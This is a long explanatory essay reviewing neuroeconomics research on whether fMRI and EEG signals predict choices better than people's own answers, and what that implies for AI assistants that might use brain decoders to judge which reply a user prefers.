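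Such a test can easily go wrong, as it did with the team's first ten participants, whom it left out of these figures. They chose from 200 pairs, so the same snacks kept reappearing, and the models were right well over 80% of the time. The researchers thought this was too good to be true and found the reason. Among 45,000 points in the brain, one will by chance have been active only when the person saw, say, pretzels. Suppose she picks pretzels over crackers and crackers over raisins in the pairs used for fitting. The model can then use that point to identify pretzels and correctly predict that she will pick them over raisins, without any measure of how much she likes each snack.

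Smith and colleagues did not test whether the scans add anything to what people say. Participants rated how much they liked each snack only after choosing, and the researchers left the comparison for later work.

### Why the predictions are so weak

In 2011 Ifat Levy and colleagues published a similar experiment with 12 people and 20 goods, including DVDs, posters and lottery tickets. They scanned people looking at each good, then had them choose between all 190 possible pairs, twice. They predicted that each person would pick whichever good had produced more activity in a value area. Predictions based on the medial prefrontal cortex were right 56% of the time. Accuracy was highest, at 83%, for choices between the top and bottom goods in each person's neural ranking. Each person had only one such pair and chose from it twice, so the 83% is based on only 24 choices.

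Ownership explains some of the errors, since people may value a DVD highly but not choose it because they already own it. When Levy's team left out goods that participants owned or had never heard of, accuracy rose to 57%. Smith and colleagues raise a different concern. Because Levy's participants sometimes had to choose between a good and a sum of money while in the scanner, they may have considered every good as a possible purchase, which would make their choices easier to predict.

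The participants themselves were far more consistent than the predictions. When a pair came up for the second time, they made the same choice about 91% of the time. Webb, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Random Utility*, used this repetition to work out where the errors came from. Their model starts from

P(choose i over j) = Φ((vᵢ − vⱼ) / σ),

where vᵢ and vⱼ are the subjective values of the two goods and Φ, as before, is the cumulative normal curve. The σ stands for neural noise, the random variation in how the brain values goods and compares them. Because of this noise, a person sometimes picks the good that she usually values less.

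Researchers observe only a reading of v, which contains measurement error. Repeated choices let them separate this error from neural noise. Neural noise differs each time a person chooses, but the measurement error is the same for both choices because the reading comes from a single earlier scan. If someone picks the DVD twice although the scan showed a much higher value for the poster, the scan was probably wrong. Across all the pairs, Webb and colleagues estimated that the measurement error was about 4.7 times as large as the neural noise. Variances are the squares of these sizes, so measurement error accounts for 4.7² / (4.7² + 1²), or about 96%, of the combined variance.

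Suppose a participant values one good one unit more than another, and the neural noise σ is also one unit. An observer who knew her values perfectly would predict that she picks the better good with probability Φ(1), or 84%. If the one-unit difference comes from a scan, the measurement error adds to the neural noise. Assuming the error is independent of the reading, the total noise is √(1² + 4.7²), or about 4.8, and the predicted probability falls to Φ(1/4.8), or about 58%, even though she is as sure of what she wants as before.

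Five of the goods were lottery tickets with an even chance of winning a prize of between $10 and $30, and participants chose the bigger prizes. But a model that ignored measurement error predicted that raising the prize above $10 would increase demand by only 2% based on activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, or 5% based on activity in the striatum. Correcting for the error raised these figures to roughly 10% and 20%, which is still a weak response given that everybody wanted the bigger prizes.

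Webb and colleagues call 4.7 an upper bound, because their method treats the errors for different pairs as independent even when the pairs share a good. Their "measurement error" includes the limits of the scanner, changes in value between the scan and the choice, and mistakes in picking the relevant brain region. Activity in the occipital cortex, a visual area used as a control, didn't predict choices at all, yet the same calculation gave it an error of 4.76, against 4.73 for the medial prefrontal cortex. The figure therefore seems to mostly reflect how much of a person's stable preference the reading fails to capture, for whatever reason. If so, a better scanner would solve only part of the problem.

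More repetition would reduce the random part of the error. Levy's team averaged 11 viewings of each good, whereas a user normally reads a chatbot's reply once. If all the error were random, using one viewing instead of 11 would make the error √11, or about 3.3, times larger. The one-unit difference in the example would then imply a probability of about 53%.

Webb and colleagues also compared the scans with two public facts about each product, its price and its Amazon star rating. Predictions from brain activity were right 57.9% or 60.3% of the time, depending on the scoring method, while predictions from price and stars were right 64.5% or 65.4%. The researchers describe the scans as barely on a par with price and stars, which overstates how well the scans did. Combining everything raised accuracy to 69.6% or 71.0%. The researchers calculated these figures on the same choices they used to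 fit the models, but they report that the results held up when they kept back half the data for testing.

A gain of about five points suggests that the scans contained something personal that wasn't in strangers' ratings. However, part of the brain score came from three people for whom the fitted relationship linked more activity to a lower chance of an option being chosen, which is hard to reconcile with a signal for value. The comparison also left out the participants' own ratings, though asking people is the obvious way to learn their personal tastes. The brain data cost roughly $50,000 to produce.

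### What brain data adds to people's own answers

For *Neural Predictors of Purchases* (2007), Knutson, Rick and colleagues scanned 26 people as they decided whether to buy each of 80 products. Participants saw the product for four seconds, then saw its price, and then answered yes or no. After the scan, they reported how much they liked each product and what they would have been willing to pay for it.

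The researchers compared three models by their pseudo-R², a measure of fit that is zero for a model that explains nothing and approaches one for a perfect fit. The model based on people's answers scored 0.528, the model based on activity in three brain regions scored 0.105, and the model that used both scored 0.533. The brain data made a statistically significant contribution "above and beyond" the answers, but raised the fit by only 0.005.

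Knutson and colleagues scored all three models on the same data they had used to fit them. They also tested the brain data alone by cross-validation, predicting cases left out of the fitting, and got 60% right, which they compared with a 50% baseline. But participants bought only about 30% of the products, so always guessing "no" would have been right about 70% of the time, unless the test contained equal numbers of purchases and refusals.

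Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017), in *When Brain Beats Behavior*, made a stricter comparison. Thirty people in a scanner read appeals for 36 documentary films on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter and decided whether to contribute from money the researchers had given them. One decision, picked at random, was carried out. Afterwards participants rated how much they liked each project, how likely it was to succeed and how it made them feel. The researchers fitted their models to 80% of the decisions and tested them on the rest, after balancing the yes and no decisions so that guessing would score 50%.

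On this test the answers predicted 86.4% of decisions and brain activity predicted 57.8%. The two together predicted 85.7%, slightly less than the answers alone. Using brain activity from the whole brain, instead of a few chosen regions, and no answers did little better than 57.8%, at 58.7%.

The 86.4% may be inflated, because participants gave their ratings after deciding, and someone who has just agreed to pay for a film may rate it more highly to match that decision. The purchase experiment has the same weakness. The brain data also had an advantage, because the researchers recorded it in the last seconds before each decision. Neither experiment tested how well an answer given in advance would have predicted the choice.

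In *Machines learn neuromarketing* (Hakim, Klorfeld and colleagues, 2021), participants wore a portable EEG device with eight electrodes while they watched commercials for six food products. They then filled in a questionnaire before choosing between the products. With the questionnaire alone, the researchers could tell a person's most preferred product from her least preferred one about 64.4% of the time. Adding EEG raised this to 68.5% on data that they hadn't used to fit the models.

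This is better evidence of added value than anything in the two scanner experiments, but still modest. The analysis covered 31 people, and Hakim and colleagues accept that such a small sample may limit how robust their results are. They also tried several learning algorithms. A later review lists accuracies of 69%, 67%, 63% and 60% for four of them, so the headline figure comes from the best one. The questionnaire was a standard one from the advertising industry, and it may have predicted choices less well than asking people directly which of two products they would rather have.

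Hakim and colleagues also report that EEG cut the error in predicting people's rankings of all six products from 2.39 to 1.91, a 20% reduction. This result is hard to interpret. If the error is measured in places on a ranking from 1 to 6, predicting the middle rank of 3.5 for every product would give a smaller error, 1.71.

A person's earlier choices predict her later ones better than any of these recordings do. In the 2007 experiment each product came up twice, and the second time people bought 87% of the products they had bought the first time and refused 95% of those they had refused. A record of what a user picked last week may therefore be better evidence for an assistant of what she wants than a recording of her brain today, at least when she faces the same options again.

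These experiments involved snacks, films and household goods, so people had little reason to mislead the researchers or themselves. Brain data might be more useful where people's answers are least reliable, which is where Smith and colleagues intend to use it. They note that answers to hypothetical questions are inflated and lean towards options that seem virtuous. They plan to learn how brain responses relate to real choices where researchers can observe both, then use that relationship to estimate choices that nobody can observe, such as how much people would pay to protect a coastline.

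One objection is that the predictions would be used in exactly the cases where nobody could check them. Smith and colleagues reply that economists extrapolate beyond their data all the time. They argue that if the relationship between brain activity and choice holds across many similar cases that researchers can check, it is reasonable to rely on it in cases they can't. This seems right in principle, but their own evidence covers only snacks. For the argument to apply to an AI assistant, researchers would have to show that a decoder stays accurate across many kinds of request, including some where people's answers are known to be wrong.

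### High accuracy figures from EEG

EEG is much cheaper than fMRI and attracts most of the commercial interest. In *Using EEG to Predict Consumers' Future Choices*, Telpaz, Webb and Levy (2015) recorded people's EEG as they looked at products one at a time, then used the recordings to predict their later choices. As in the fMRI data, the larger the difference in activity between two products, the more often the predictions were right. But according to Hakim and colleagues, Telpaz and colleagues didn't check whether EEG improved on what people could have told them.

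Hakim and colleagues found only two earlier EEG studies that had tested whether EEG could improve on predictions from standard marketing measures. In one, EEG didn't improve predictions of how well advertising works. In the other, it improved predictions of films' box-office takings, but the researchers didn't test the model on new data or predict individuals' choices.

A few other researchers compared EEG with answers to a single question. *Brain responses to movie trailers predict individual preferences for movies* (2015) compared it with people's stated preferences for films. Rotterdam School of Management (2015) announced "the first evidence" that brain measures can significantly improve predictions of consumer choice, although Knutson and colleagues had reported a small gain eight years earlier. Hakim and colleagues classify the trailer experiment as one that fitted a model to its data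 without testing it on other data.

*A systematic review of the prediction of consumer preference using EEG measures* (Byrne, Bonfiglio and colleagues, 2022) covered 174 papers and found mixed results for every measure. For example, the P200, a change in voltage about 200 milliseconds after something appears, was smaller for things people preferred in some experiments and larger in others. The review rates two measures as the most reliable signs of preference. One is the late positive potential, a slower response, though the review notes that it mainly reflects how strongly people feel and may not separate liking from disliking. The other is frontal alpha asymmetry, a difference in rhythm between the left and right sides of the front of the head, which can separate liking from disliking.

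Some EEG decoders look surprisingly accurate, given how inconsistent the individual measures are. Byrne and colleagues list accuracies of up to 96% and suggest that machine learning could overcome this inconsistency. There are good reasons to doubt that the decoders predict choices as well as these figures imply.

Most of the decoders in the review learned to reproduce what people had said, such as whether they liked or disliked a product. Such a decoder's accuracy measures how often it agrees with those answers. It can't show that the decoder is better than the answers, because every disagreement counts as the decoder's mistake. The same limit applies to the decoder that Zhang and colleagues trained on button presses. Anyone who can press a button can give the same information directly, without the decoder's errors.

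Some of the high figures may also be artefacts. Byrne and colleagues warn about overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its training data and fails on new cases. The name-tag problem is harder to spot, because the model appears to pass a proper test on choices it hasn't seen. Smith and colleagues noticed it only because 80% seemed implausibly good for fMRI. Scores also depend heavily on the details of the analysis. Two papers by the same team, using the same public recordings, reported 62% and 81% for the same type of algorithm.

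To settle the question, an experiment would need to ask people what they prefer, then record their brain activity, observe their real choices between options that were not used to train the decoder, and report how accurately those choices can be predicted with and without the recording. Hakim and colleagues come closest, but they predicted the easiest comparison, between each person's favourite and least favourite options, whereas an AI developer usually wants to know which of two decent replies a user prefers.

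### Forecasting a market from a few brains

The crowdfunding experiment had a second part, whose results explain the title *When Brain Beats Behavior*. When Genevsky and colleagues scanned their 30 participants, nobody knew which of the 36 films would reach their funding goals on Kickstarter. Weeks later, 18 had succeeded and 18 had failed. The researchers averaged each film's data across the participants and tried to forecast these outcomes, an approach known as neuroforecasting.

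A model based on the participants' own decisions and ratings classified 52.9% of market outcomes correctly, which was not significantly better than guessing. A model based on activity in selected brain regions got 59.1% right, and one based on the whole brain got 67%. Most of the information came from the nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex helped to predict what individual participants would do, but not how the market would behave.

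| Crowdfunding experiment | Participants' answers or behaviour | Activity in selected brain regions | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each participant decided | 86.4% | 57.8% | 85.7% |
| Whether the film succeeded on Kickstarter | 52.9% | 59.1% | 56.5% |

Genevsky and colleagues repeated the experiment with 32 new participants and 36 other films. This time, behaviour and ratings predicted the outcomes with 55.8% accuracy and brain activity with 61.1%. Activity in the accumbens again forecast the outcomes. The replication is a strength, since most findings in this area rest on a single experiment.

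The accuracy figures are less impressive when compared with simpler rules. In the repeat experiment, 22 of the 36 films failed to reach their goal, so someone who forecast failure every time would have been right 61.1% of the time. In the original experiment, success varied with the type of picture in the appeal: 83% of appeals with a face succeeded, against 50% of those showing mainly text and 17% of those showing a place. There were 12 appeals of each type, so someone who predicted success for faces and failure for places, and guessed on the text, would have been right about 72% of the time. That rule relies on hindsight, and the link between accumbens activity and success remained when the researchers took picture type into account. Still, an easily observed feature of the appeal could have predicted success about as well as the brain scans did.

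The accumbens also may not be the right region to measure in every market. Genevsky and colleagues cite one earlier study that used accumbens activity to forecast song downloads and another that used activity in the medial prefrontal cortex to forecast how many people would call in response to health advertisements.

### Why a market forecast does not carry over to a person

Groups are easier to predict than individuals partly because random errors cancel out. Smith and colleagues predicted a group's average liking for new snacks more accurately than they had predicted individual choices, even though the group included the people for whom the individual models had failed. But cancelling errors can't fully explain the crowdfunding result. The researchers averaged people's decisions and brain activity across the group in the same way, and the decisions still didn't forecast the market.

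Genevsky and colleagues explain this by the order of events in the brain. On their account, people first have a quick emotional reaction, which involves the accumbens. They then weigh it with other considerations, such as risk, cost and their own circumstances, which involves the medial prefrontal cortex. The first reaction is similar across people, while the later considerations vary. The timing fits this account, because activity in the accumbens began to predict people's decisions before activity in the medial prefrontal cortex did.

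A simple sum shows what follows. Suppose the value of a film to one person is

value = broad appeal + what her group shares + what is particular to her.

Suppose film X has a broad appeal of 2 and film Y has a broad appeal of 1. The participants are mostly students, and suppose they all mark X down by 2, perhaps because they have seen too many films on its subject. X is then worth 0 to the average participant and Y is worth 1, so most of them choose Y. Averaging over 30 students removes their individual differences but not the markdown they share. The wider public isn't tired of the subject, so it funds X.

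Now suppose that activity in the accumbens reflects only broad appeal. It will be higher for X, which correctly predicts the market's choice but wrongly predicts the choices of most people in the scanner, who chose Y. In this example, the signal predicts the market better than the participants' behaviour does because it leaves out the factors specific to them that shaped their choices. Predicting an individual's choice would require including those factors, which her answers already reflect.

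The real signal is less pure than that. Accumbens activity did help to predict individual decisions, as we would expect if broad appeal is one part of what a film is worth to each person. Nobody has measured the three parts separately, so the account remains a hypothesis. But it would explain why the same recordings forecast the market better than people's behaviour did, yet predicted those people's decisions far less well than their answers did.

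Neuroforecasting could therefore help a company find out which version of a product will appeal to most people, but it is poorly suited to an assistant meant to serve one person. Most people enjoy praise, so a signal of broad appeal would probably favour the flattering reply to the cover letter for nearly everyone. The woman who picked the critical reply had her own reasons, such as needing the job, which this signal would not reflect.

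## When brain, words and actions disagree, which should count?

People's answers predict their choices far better than brain recordings do, but the best predictor isn't necessarily the source an AI assistant should follow. Someone might correctly predict that a recovering alcoholic will drink tonight and still be wrong to pour him a glass. Statements and choices both mislead in well-known ways, which is the best argument for also consulting brain signals. These signals can sometimes give good reason to doubt a choice, but it is much harder to use them to establish what the person would rather have.

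### How words and choices mislead

On average, people overstate what they would pay by a factor of about three, which economists call hypothetical bias. They don't have to pay the amount they name, so they can use their answer to show support for a good cause or to please the person asking.

If people exaggerated every amount they would pay by the same factor, their answers would still rank two options in the right order. Uneven exaggeration can reverse that order. Suppose a man says he would pay $30 to protect a coastline and $20 for a good dinner, but would really pay $5 and $15. His answers rank the coastline first, even though he would pay more for the dinner.

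Ratings have a different problem. A scale from one to seven has no units, so people decide for themselves what each number means. *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics* (Bernheim, 2008) suggests that people may use the midpoint for whatever is typical in their current situation. A user who has grown used to excellent replies might give a four to a reply she would have given a six last year.

Social pressure distorts choices as well as words. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) discusses an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who takes the largest apple at home is offered a large, a medium and a small one. He takes the medium apple, but if the large one is gone, he takes the small one. No ranking of the apples alone fits both choices, because he picks medium over small in the first case and small over medium in the second. He may be following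 a rule of politeness, seeking his host's approval, or preferring not to take the biggest apple in company. We can't tell which from his choices, but we might if he explained his reasons.

Some choices are mistakes and don't show what a person wants. In *The case for mindful economics*, the economist Camerer discusses American tourists in London who look left before crossing the road, as they would at home, and step in front of cars coming from the right.

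People can even be wrong about what they have just chosen. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes an experiment in which cocaine users could press either of two buttons. On one day, one button delivered salt water and the other delivered a dose of cocaine too low to feel or to measurably affect the heart. The users said both were placebos and often insisted they had tried both equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

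A brain recording might not have resolved this conflict. It might well have agreed with the button presses, and we still wouldn't know whether the users enjoyed the drug or were glad to be taking it.

### "Wanting" and "liking"

Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge separate two things that usually go together. "Liking" is the pleasure of getting something. "Wanting", which they write in quotation marks and also call incentive salience, is the pull that a reward, or a cue associated with it, has on someone. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains that wanting something in the ordinary sense means having a goal in mind. A smoker can therefore "want" a cigarette in Robinson and Berridge's sense while having the goal of quitting.

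The first evidence came from rats' facial reactions. Like human infants, rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so researchers can measure immediate pleasure without offering a choice. Blocking dopamine didn't make sugar less pleasant to rats, although most neuroscientists in the 1980s thought that dopamine produced pleasure. Researchers then destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in rats' striatum. These rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, but they showed the normal signs of enjoying a sweet solution when researchers put it in their mouths. In other experiments, stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food without any sign that they enjoyed it more.

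Robinson and Berridge report similar results in people. Suppressing dopamine reduced how much people said they wanted rewards, including drugs, but not how much they liked them. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they were apathetic about such rewards. "Wanting" can also be unconscious. When researchers flashed happy or angry faces too briefly for people to see, people's desire for a drink changed, although they noticed no change in their feelings.

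*The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain* (Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge, 2020) describes an experiment in which rats pursued a rod that gave them painful shocks. Whenever a rat encountered the rod, the researchers used light to stimulate cells in its amygdala, a region involved in emotion. The rats repeatedly shocked themselves and also pursued cues associated with the shocks. The stimulation recruited brain circuits that normally respond to rewards. In a November 2025 follow-up, *Wanting what hurts*, rats climbed over a barrier to reach the rod. The researchers caution that the animals may have "wanted" the rod itself, while the shocks remained unpleasant.

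Anyone who used activity in these circuits to measure value would conclude that the rod was good for the rats, and so would anyone who judged by the rats' behaviour. The same urge can produce both the brain activity and the behaviour, so their agreement is weak evidence of what is good for someone.

Some researchers doubt that "wanting" and "liking" are so deeply divided. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* sets out Edmund Rolls's theory that the same specification of a reward produces both the drive to get it and the emotion on receiving it. Only one mechanism would then need to evolve to identify what is worth pursuing. Many of the clearest separations between "wanting" and "liking" come from drugs, disease or direct brain stimulation. These cases show that the two can occur separately, but not how often they do when someone reads two replies from a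 chatbot.

Still, a developer can't ignore the possibility that someone is drawn to a chatbot without enjoying it. Suppose a user opens a chatbot whenever her phone buzzes and later regrets the lost sleep. If activity in her ventral striatum rose at each buzz, that would be evidence that she was drawn to the chatbot. It wouldn't show that she enjoyed the conversations, and it would be a poor reason to send her more notifications.

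### The dispute over "mindless economics"

Some economists would object to using a brain signal to correct a choice, however well the signal measured pleasure. The best-known statement of this view is Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2011, written by 2005). They oppose using physiological evidence to accept or reject economic models. They also oppose replacing "choice utility", which governs what people choose, with "true utility", which is supposed to measure what makes them happy.

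The economics blog Noahpinion, in *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), quotes Gul and Pesendorfer's central argument, which concerns new theories of choice prompted by brain evidence. If such a theory predicts different choices from existing theories, economists can test it by observing choices. If it predicts the same choices, it adds nothing. Either way, the brain evidence has no further role once the predictions are clear. Gul and Pesendorfer add that economists who judge welfare by anything other than choices are engaging in "a form of social activism", because they are telling people to change their preferences or asking someone in authority to intervene.

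Camerer replies that Gul and Pesendorfer have only offered a definition of economics. If economics is about choices alone, brain data are irrelevant to it by definition, whether or not they are informative. He also disputes their claim that nobody had used brain imaging to observe a quantity that governs choice. He and his colleagues had studied ambiguity aversion, the dislike of bets with unknown odds. People who were less averse had less activity in the orbitofrontal cortex. The researchers extended this relationship to zero activity and predicted that patients with damage to that region would score 0.85 on their measure. When they later estimated the score from patients' choices, they got 0.82.

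The result answers the claim that this can't be done, but it concerned a group of patients, and the researchers relied on choices to confirm it. The brain data anticipated what the choices would reveal but didn't correct those choices. Camerer himself says we should preferably judge whether a choice is a mistake by looking at the person's other choices. For example, the tourist in London would choose to look right if someone reminded him which way the traffic came.

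Franz Dietrich and Christian List raise a deeper objection, that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists study broken pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Choices can likewise be evidence of preferences without being preferences themselves. Our best theories explain choices in terms of preferences and beliefs, so Dietrich and List argue that we should accept these mental states as real, just as physicists accept electrons.

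Noahpinion gives an example from finance of why the difference matters. A standard formula for the price of an asset is

p = E[mx],

where E stands for the expected value, m depends on investors' preferences and x on what the asset will pay. If the price falls, the price alone can't show whether investors' preferences or their beliefs have changed. A survey of their expectations might.

The woman with the cover letter could have clicked A because she values frankness for its own sake or only because she believes that harsh criticism produces better letters, and her click doesn't show which. If she has only the belief and it is false, a good assistant should correct it, but there is nothing to correct if she values frankness for its own sake.

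However, Dietrich and List's argument gives brain recordings no special standing. They say we can explain why a cat comes into the kitchen better by citing its belief that there is food there and its desire to eat than by tracing its neural activity. If the food moves to the living room, we can easily revise the first explanation but not the second. On this view, brain data may help us choose between two accounts of someone's preferences, but those accounts are still about her mind. Similarly, Econlib (2006) treats evidence about the mind as always relevant to economics and evidence about the brain as only sometimes relevant.

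### When brain evidence can disqualify a choice

Bernheim takes a position between Camerer's and that of Gul and Pesendorfer. He rejects the idea that well-being is just brain activity. He imagines an authority that exploits everyone while secretly keeping them connected to machines that reproduce the brain activity of a pleasant life. Almost nobody would call that a good life, because people also care about freedom and knowing what is real.

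Bernheim also considers a case where someone chooses A over B however and whenever the choice comes up, while a brain measure clearly indicates B. He would not overrule the choice, and would assume that the measure had missed something that mattered to the person.

Bernheim's answer changes when the person's own choices conflict. He and Antonio Rangel have proposed a rule for such cases: x is better than y for someone if she never chooses y when both are available. If she sometimes chooses x and sometimes y, the rule doesn't rank them. But economists already discount choices that people make on false or missing information, and removing those choices may leave a consistent pattern.

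Bernheim's example is a person who chooses A when someone describes the options aloud, and B when part of the description is in writing. We would go by the choice of A if we learned that the room was dark, if an eye doctor found that the person was blind, or if a scan showed damage to the brain's visual system. In each case the evidence suggests that the person didn't take in the written part.

He and Rangel apply this reasoning to a recovering alcoholic who drinks whenever he is with drinkers, but who at other times would gladly commit himself not to. They argue that addictive substances directly stimulate the brain activity that signals a better-than-expected reward, so the brain learns to forecast too large a reward when it meets a cue linked to the drug. Bernheim would use this evidence to discount the decision to drink, because it rests on a distorted forecast, and would follow the man's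 choice to commit himself instead.

In Robinson and Berridge's account, people with an addiction can feel intense urges for a drug even when they don't expect to like it much. Such a person isn't misinformed about the pleasure he will get, so Bernheim's reason for discounting his choice doesn't apply. We would need a different reason, such as that he doesn't endorse the urge.

Other economists are wary of such corrections. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticise attempts to treat departures from rational choice as errors and reconstruct the preferences supposedly hidden behind them. Bernheim (2016) partly agrees in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. He thinks people probably form an overall judgement only when they need one, so discarding a misinformed choice may leave no true preference to recover.

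### Three theories of desire

Philosophers also disagree about what desire is, and their theories differ on which of the two replies the woman desired more. The most common view is that to desire something is to be disposed to act to get it. The woman clicked A, so on this view she presumably desired it at least a little more than B. A brain recording would be indirect evidence of how she would act in other circumstances, such as when nobody could see her click.

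Warren Quinn's example of a man who feels driven to turn on every radio he sees is a problem for this view. The man doesn't enjoy the sound or see any point in having the radios on. Many people hesitate to say that he wants them on in any sense that gives him a reason to turn them on, or anyone else a reason to help him. Robinson and Berridge's "wanting" can look much like this man's urge.

Other philosophers hold that to desire something is, roughly, to be disposed to take pleasure in it, or in the thought of it. Galen Strawson imagined creatures that care deeply about the weather but can't act at all, and they seem to have desires. If the woman enjoyed B more, this theory favours B, and a good measure of pleasure would be strong evidence of what she wants. But she could also take pleasure in the thought of getting the job, which would favour A. The theory doesn't imply that only the pleasure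 of reading a reply counts.

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), Timothy Schroeder argued that action and pleasure are typical effects of desire, but that its essence lies in learning. On his theory, to desire something is to have a brain that treats it as a reward, so that representing it contributes to the signal that drives reward-based learning. He identified that signal in humans with the activity of dopamine neurons. This is the theory most favourable to brain evidence, because it makes a neural process part of what a desire is. It implies that a person could be wrong about her own desires and that a neuroscientist might in principle correct her.

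Even so, a brief rise in dopamine while she read B wouldn't show that she desired praise more than a good letter. The praise might just have been unexpected, and a desire for the job could have its largest effect on learning weeks later, when she got an interview. A headset also can't isolate the activity of dopamine neurons deep in the brain. Schroeder's theory also leaves open whether an assistant should satisfy the desires the theory identifies, since someone who desires both praise and a job still has to decide which matters more.

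### Can a decoder overrule the people who trained it?

Bernheim's argument gives a reason to side with the click when a decoder trained on thousands of clicks disagrees with one of them. Researchers treat brain activity as a sign of value only because people choose the things that produce it, or as a sign of pleasure because people report pleasure at the time. If we use a decoder trained on choices to correct what people say, we have already decided to trust choices over words, and could use the choices directly. If the decoder was trained on what people say, it is hard to see how it could show that they are wrong.

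He also puts the problem in mathematical form. Let u be a person's well-being, s her brain activity and E her situation. What she reports, h, may depend on all three:

h = R(u, s, E).

Researchers can observe h and E and parts of s, but never u. If a user in a demanding job reports less happiness than before, she may be less happy, or she may be using the scale differently. The data fit both explanations. If researchers assumed that reports always rise with well-being and depend on nothing else, the reports alone would rank her situations correctly and the brain data would be unnecessary.

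Both kinds of label also have known faults. Drawing on a laboratory experiment and surveys about important economic decisions, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky report that standard methods of inferring welfare from choices mismeasure it because preferences depend on which options are available. They found that reports of happiness and satisfaction weren't enough to measure welfare either.

Yet a decoder can be more accurate than the labels it learned from, if the errors in those labels are random. Let a be the decoder's true accuracy and e the share of clicks that misrepresent what people prefer. With two options, and if the decoder's errors are independent of people's errors, the decoder and the click agree when both are right or both are wrong:

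agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If a decoder agrees with 81% of clicks and 5% of the clicks are wrong, the decoder's true accuracy is about 84%, and the click is right in 78% of their disagreements. If 15% of the clicks are wrong, the decoder's true accuracy is about 94%, higher than the clicks' 85%, and the decoder is right in 74% of the disagreements.

So the same 81% can justify trusting either the click or the decoder, depending on how often people click wrongly. Researchers can estimate the random errors by asking people twice. But in the experiment with AI-generated images, the researchers had removed the ratings that people didn't repeat, so the decoder probably had few random errors left to correct.

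Repetition can't reveal a bias that affects every answer. If the woman clicks the reply she prefers 80% of the time, with random errors, the majority of nine clicks would be right 98% of the time. But if embarrassment about liking praise makes her click the wrong reply 60% of the time, the majority would be right only 27% of the time, compared with 40% for a single click. A decoder trained on such clicks would learn the effect of her embarrassment along with her preference.

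Training the decoder on choices that people have no reason to misrepresent would avoid this bias, as long as brain activity relates to preference in the same way in other situations. But the conditions that make answers unreliable, such as embarrassment and craving, may change that relationship, because they change brain activity as well as behaviour. A decoder trained on calm choices between snacks could make the error it was supposed to prevent, by reading the alcoholic's response to a bar as a strong preference for a drink.

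The thermometer is a more hopeful comparison. As the philosopher Hasok Chang has described, people first trusted thermometers partly because the readings roughly matched what felt hot or cold. Later they used them to correct those feelings. For example, a cellar can feel warm in winter and cool in summer although its temperature hardly changes. An instrument can therefore become more reliable than the judgements that first gave people reason to trust it.

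But besides those judgements, scientists could compare thermometers made from different materials and use fixed points such as the boiling of water. Brain researchers have no equally firm way to check a measure of preferences. They could test whether a decoder predicts later regret, or which choice someone makes after learning more, and success across many such tests would weaken Bernheim's objection. Agreement among several measures taken at the same moment would weaken it less because, as Bernheim notes, it would only show that the measures have something in common, which might not be well-being.

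### What pain researchers say about scans

Doctors face a similar conflict when a patient reports pain and a scan seems to contradict her. In some ways pain is an easier case than preference, because it is happening now and researchers can control one of its causes by changing the temperature of a probe on the skin. In 2013 Tor Wager and colleagues used fMRI to identify a pattern of brain activity that accompanies pain from heat. In experiments with 114 healthy people, the pattern distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth more than 90% of the time.

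High accuracy in those conditions doesn't make the pattern a test for pain in general. In 2016 Tim Salomons and colleagues scanned two people who had been unable to feel pain since birth. Stimuli that would hurt most people activated the regions often called the "pain matrix" much as they did in healthy volunteers. The researchers examined those regions rather than Wager's more specific pattern, but even two cases are enough to show that activity in these regions doesn't prove that someone is in pain.

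In 2017, a task force of the International Association for the Study of Pain concluded that using brain imaging as a "pain lie detector", to support or dispute a claim of chronic pain, was not warranted. It supported using imaging to study how pain works. The association also says, in the notes on its definition of pain, that doctors should respect a person's report of pain and that someone who can't communicate may still be in pain.

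If we can't use scans to overrule reports of pain, the case for using a headset to overrule a stated preference looks weak. But part of the reason for caution about pain is that a patient could lose treatment or compensation because of a false result, whereas a wrongly chosen cover letter usually does less harm. People may also know less about what will satisfy them next month than about whether they hurt now. That is a reason to question their predictions, but a brain recording made while they read a reply isn't much better evidence of their future satisfaction.

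When someone can't speak or move, carers may have no report of what the person wants to overrule. Even then, they would need to check a brain signal against other evidence, such as facial expressions or the person's past choices.

### Using the signal to ask a question

Another approach is to treat the signal as a reason to ask the person what they want, and then go by their answer. It draws on the idea of reflective endorsement, that others should act on a person's want only if the person would stand by it after thinking it over. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made a related distinction in 1971. He described an unwilling addict who wants a drug and also wants not to be moved by that desire. Both desires are his, but he identifies only with the second. A scan might detect how strong the craving is, but its strength doesn't show whether he identifies with it.

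In the cover-letter example, the assistant would keep following the woman's click on A. If the decoder repeatedly favoured gentler replies, the assistant could ask whether she would like criticism in a different tone. If she said yes, it could give her frank advice with some encouragement, which neither A nor B offered. If she said that she enjoys praise but doesn't want it from an assistant helping her find a job, it should carry on as before.

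The wording of the question can affect the answer. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed the switch in about a quarter of cases at most, and many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. If an assistant told the woman that her brain preferred B, she might accept the claim and invent reasons for it. Asking about tone without mentioning the reading would be safer.

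Questions also take time. If a decoder disagreed with 19% of clicks, an AI that asked about each disagreement would interrupt the user on nearly one choice in five. The AI could instead ask only when the disagreement persists or a mistake would be serious, which would be less irritating and would filter out some of the decoder's random errors.

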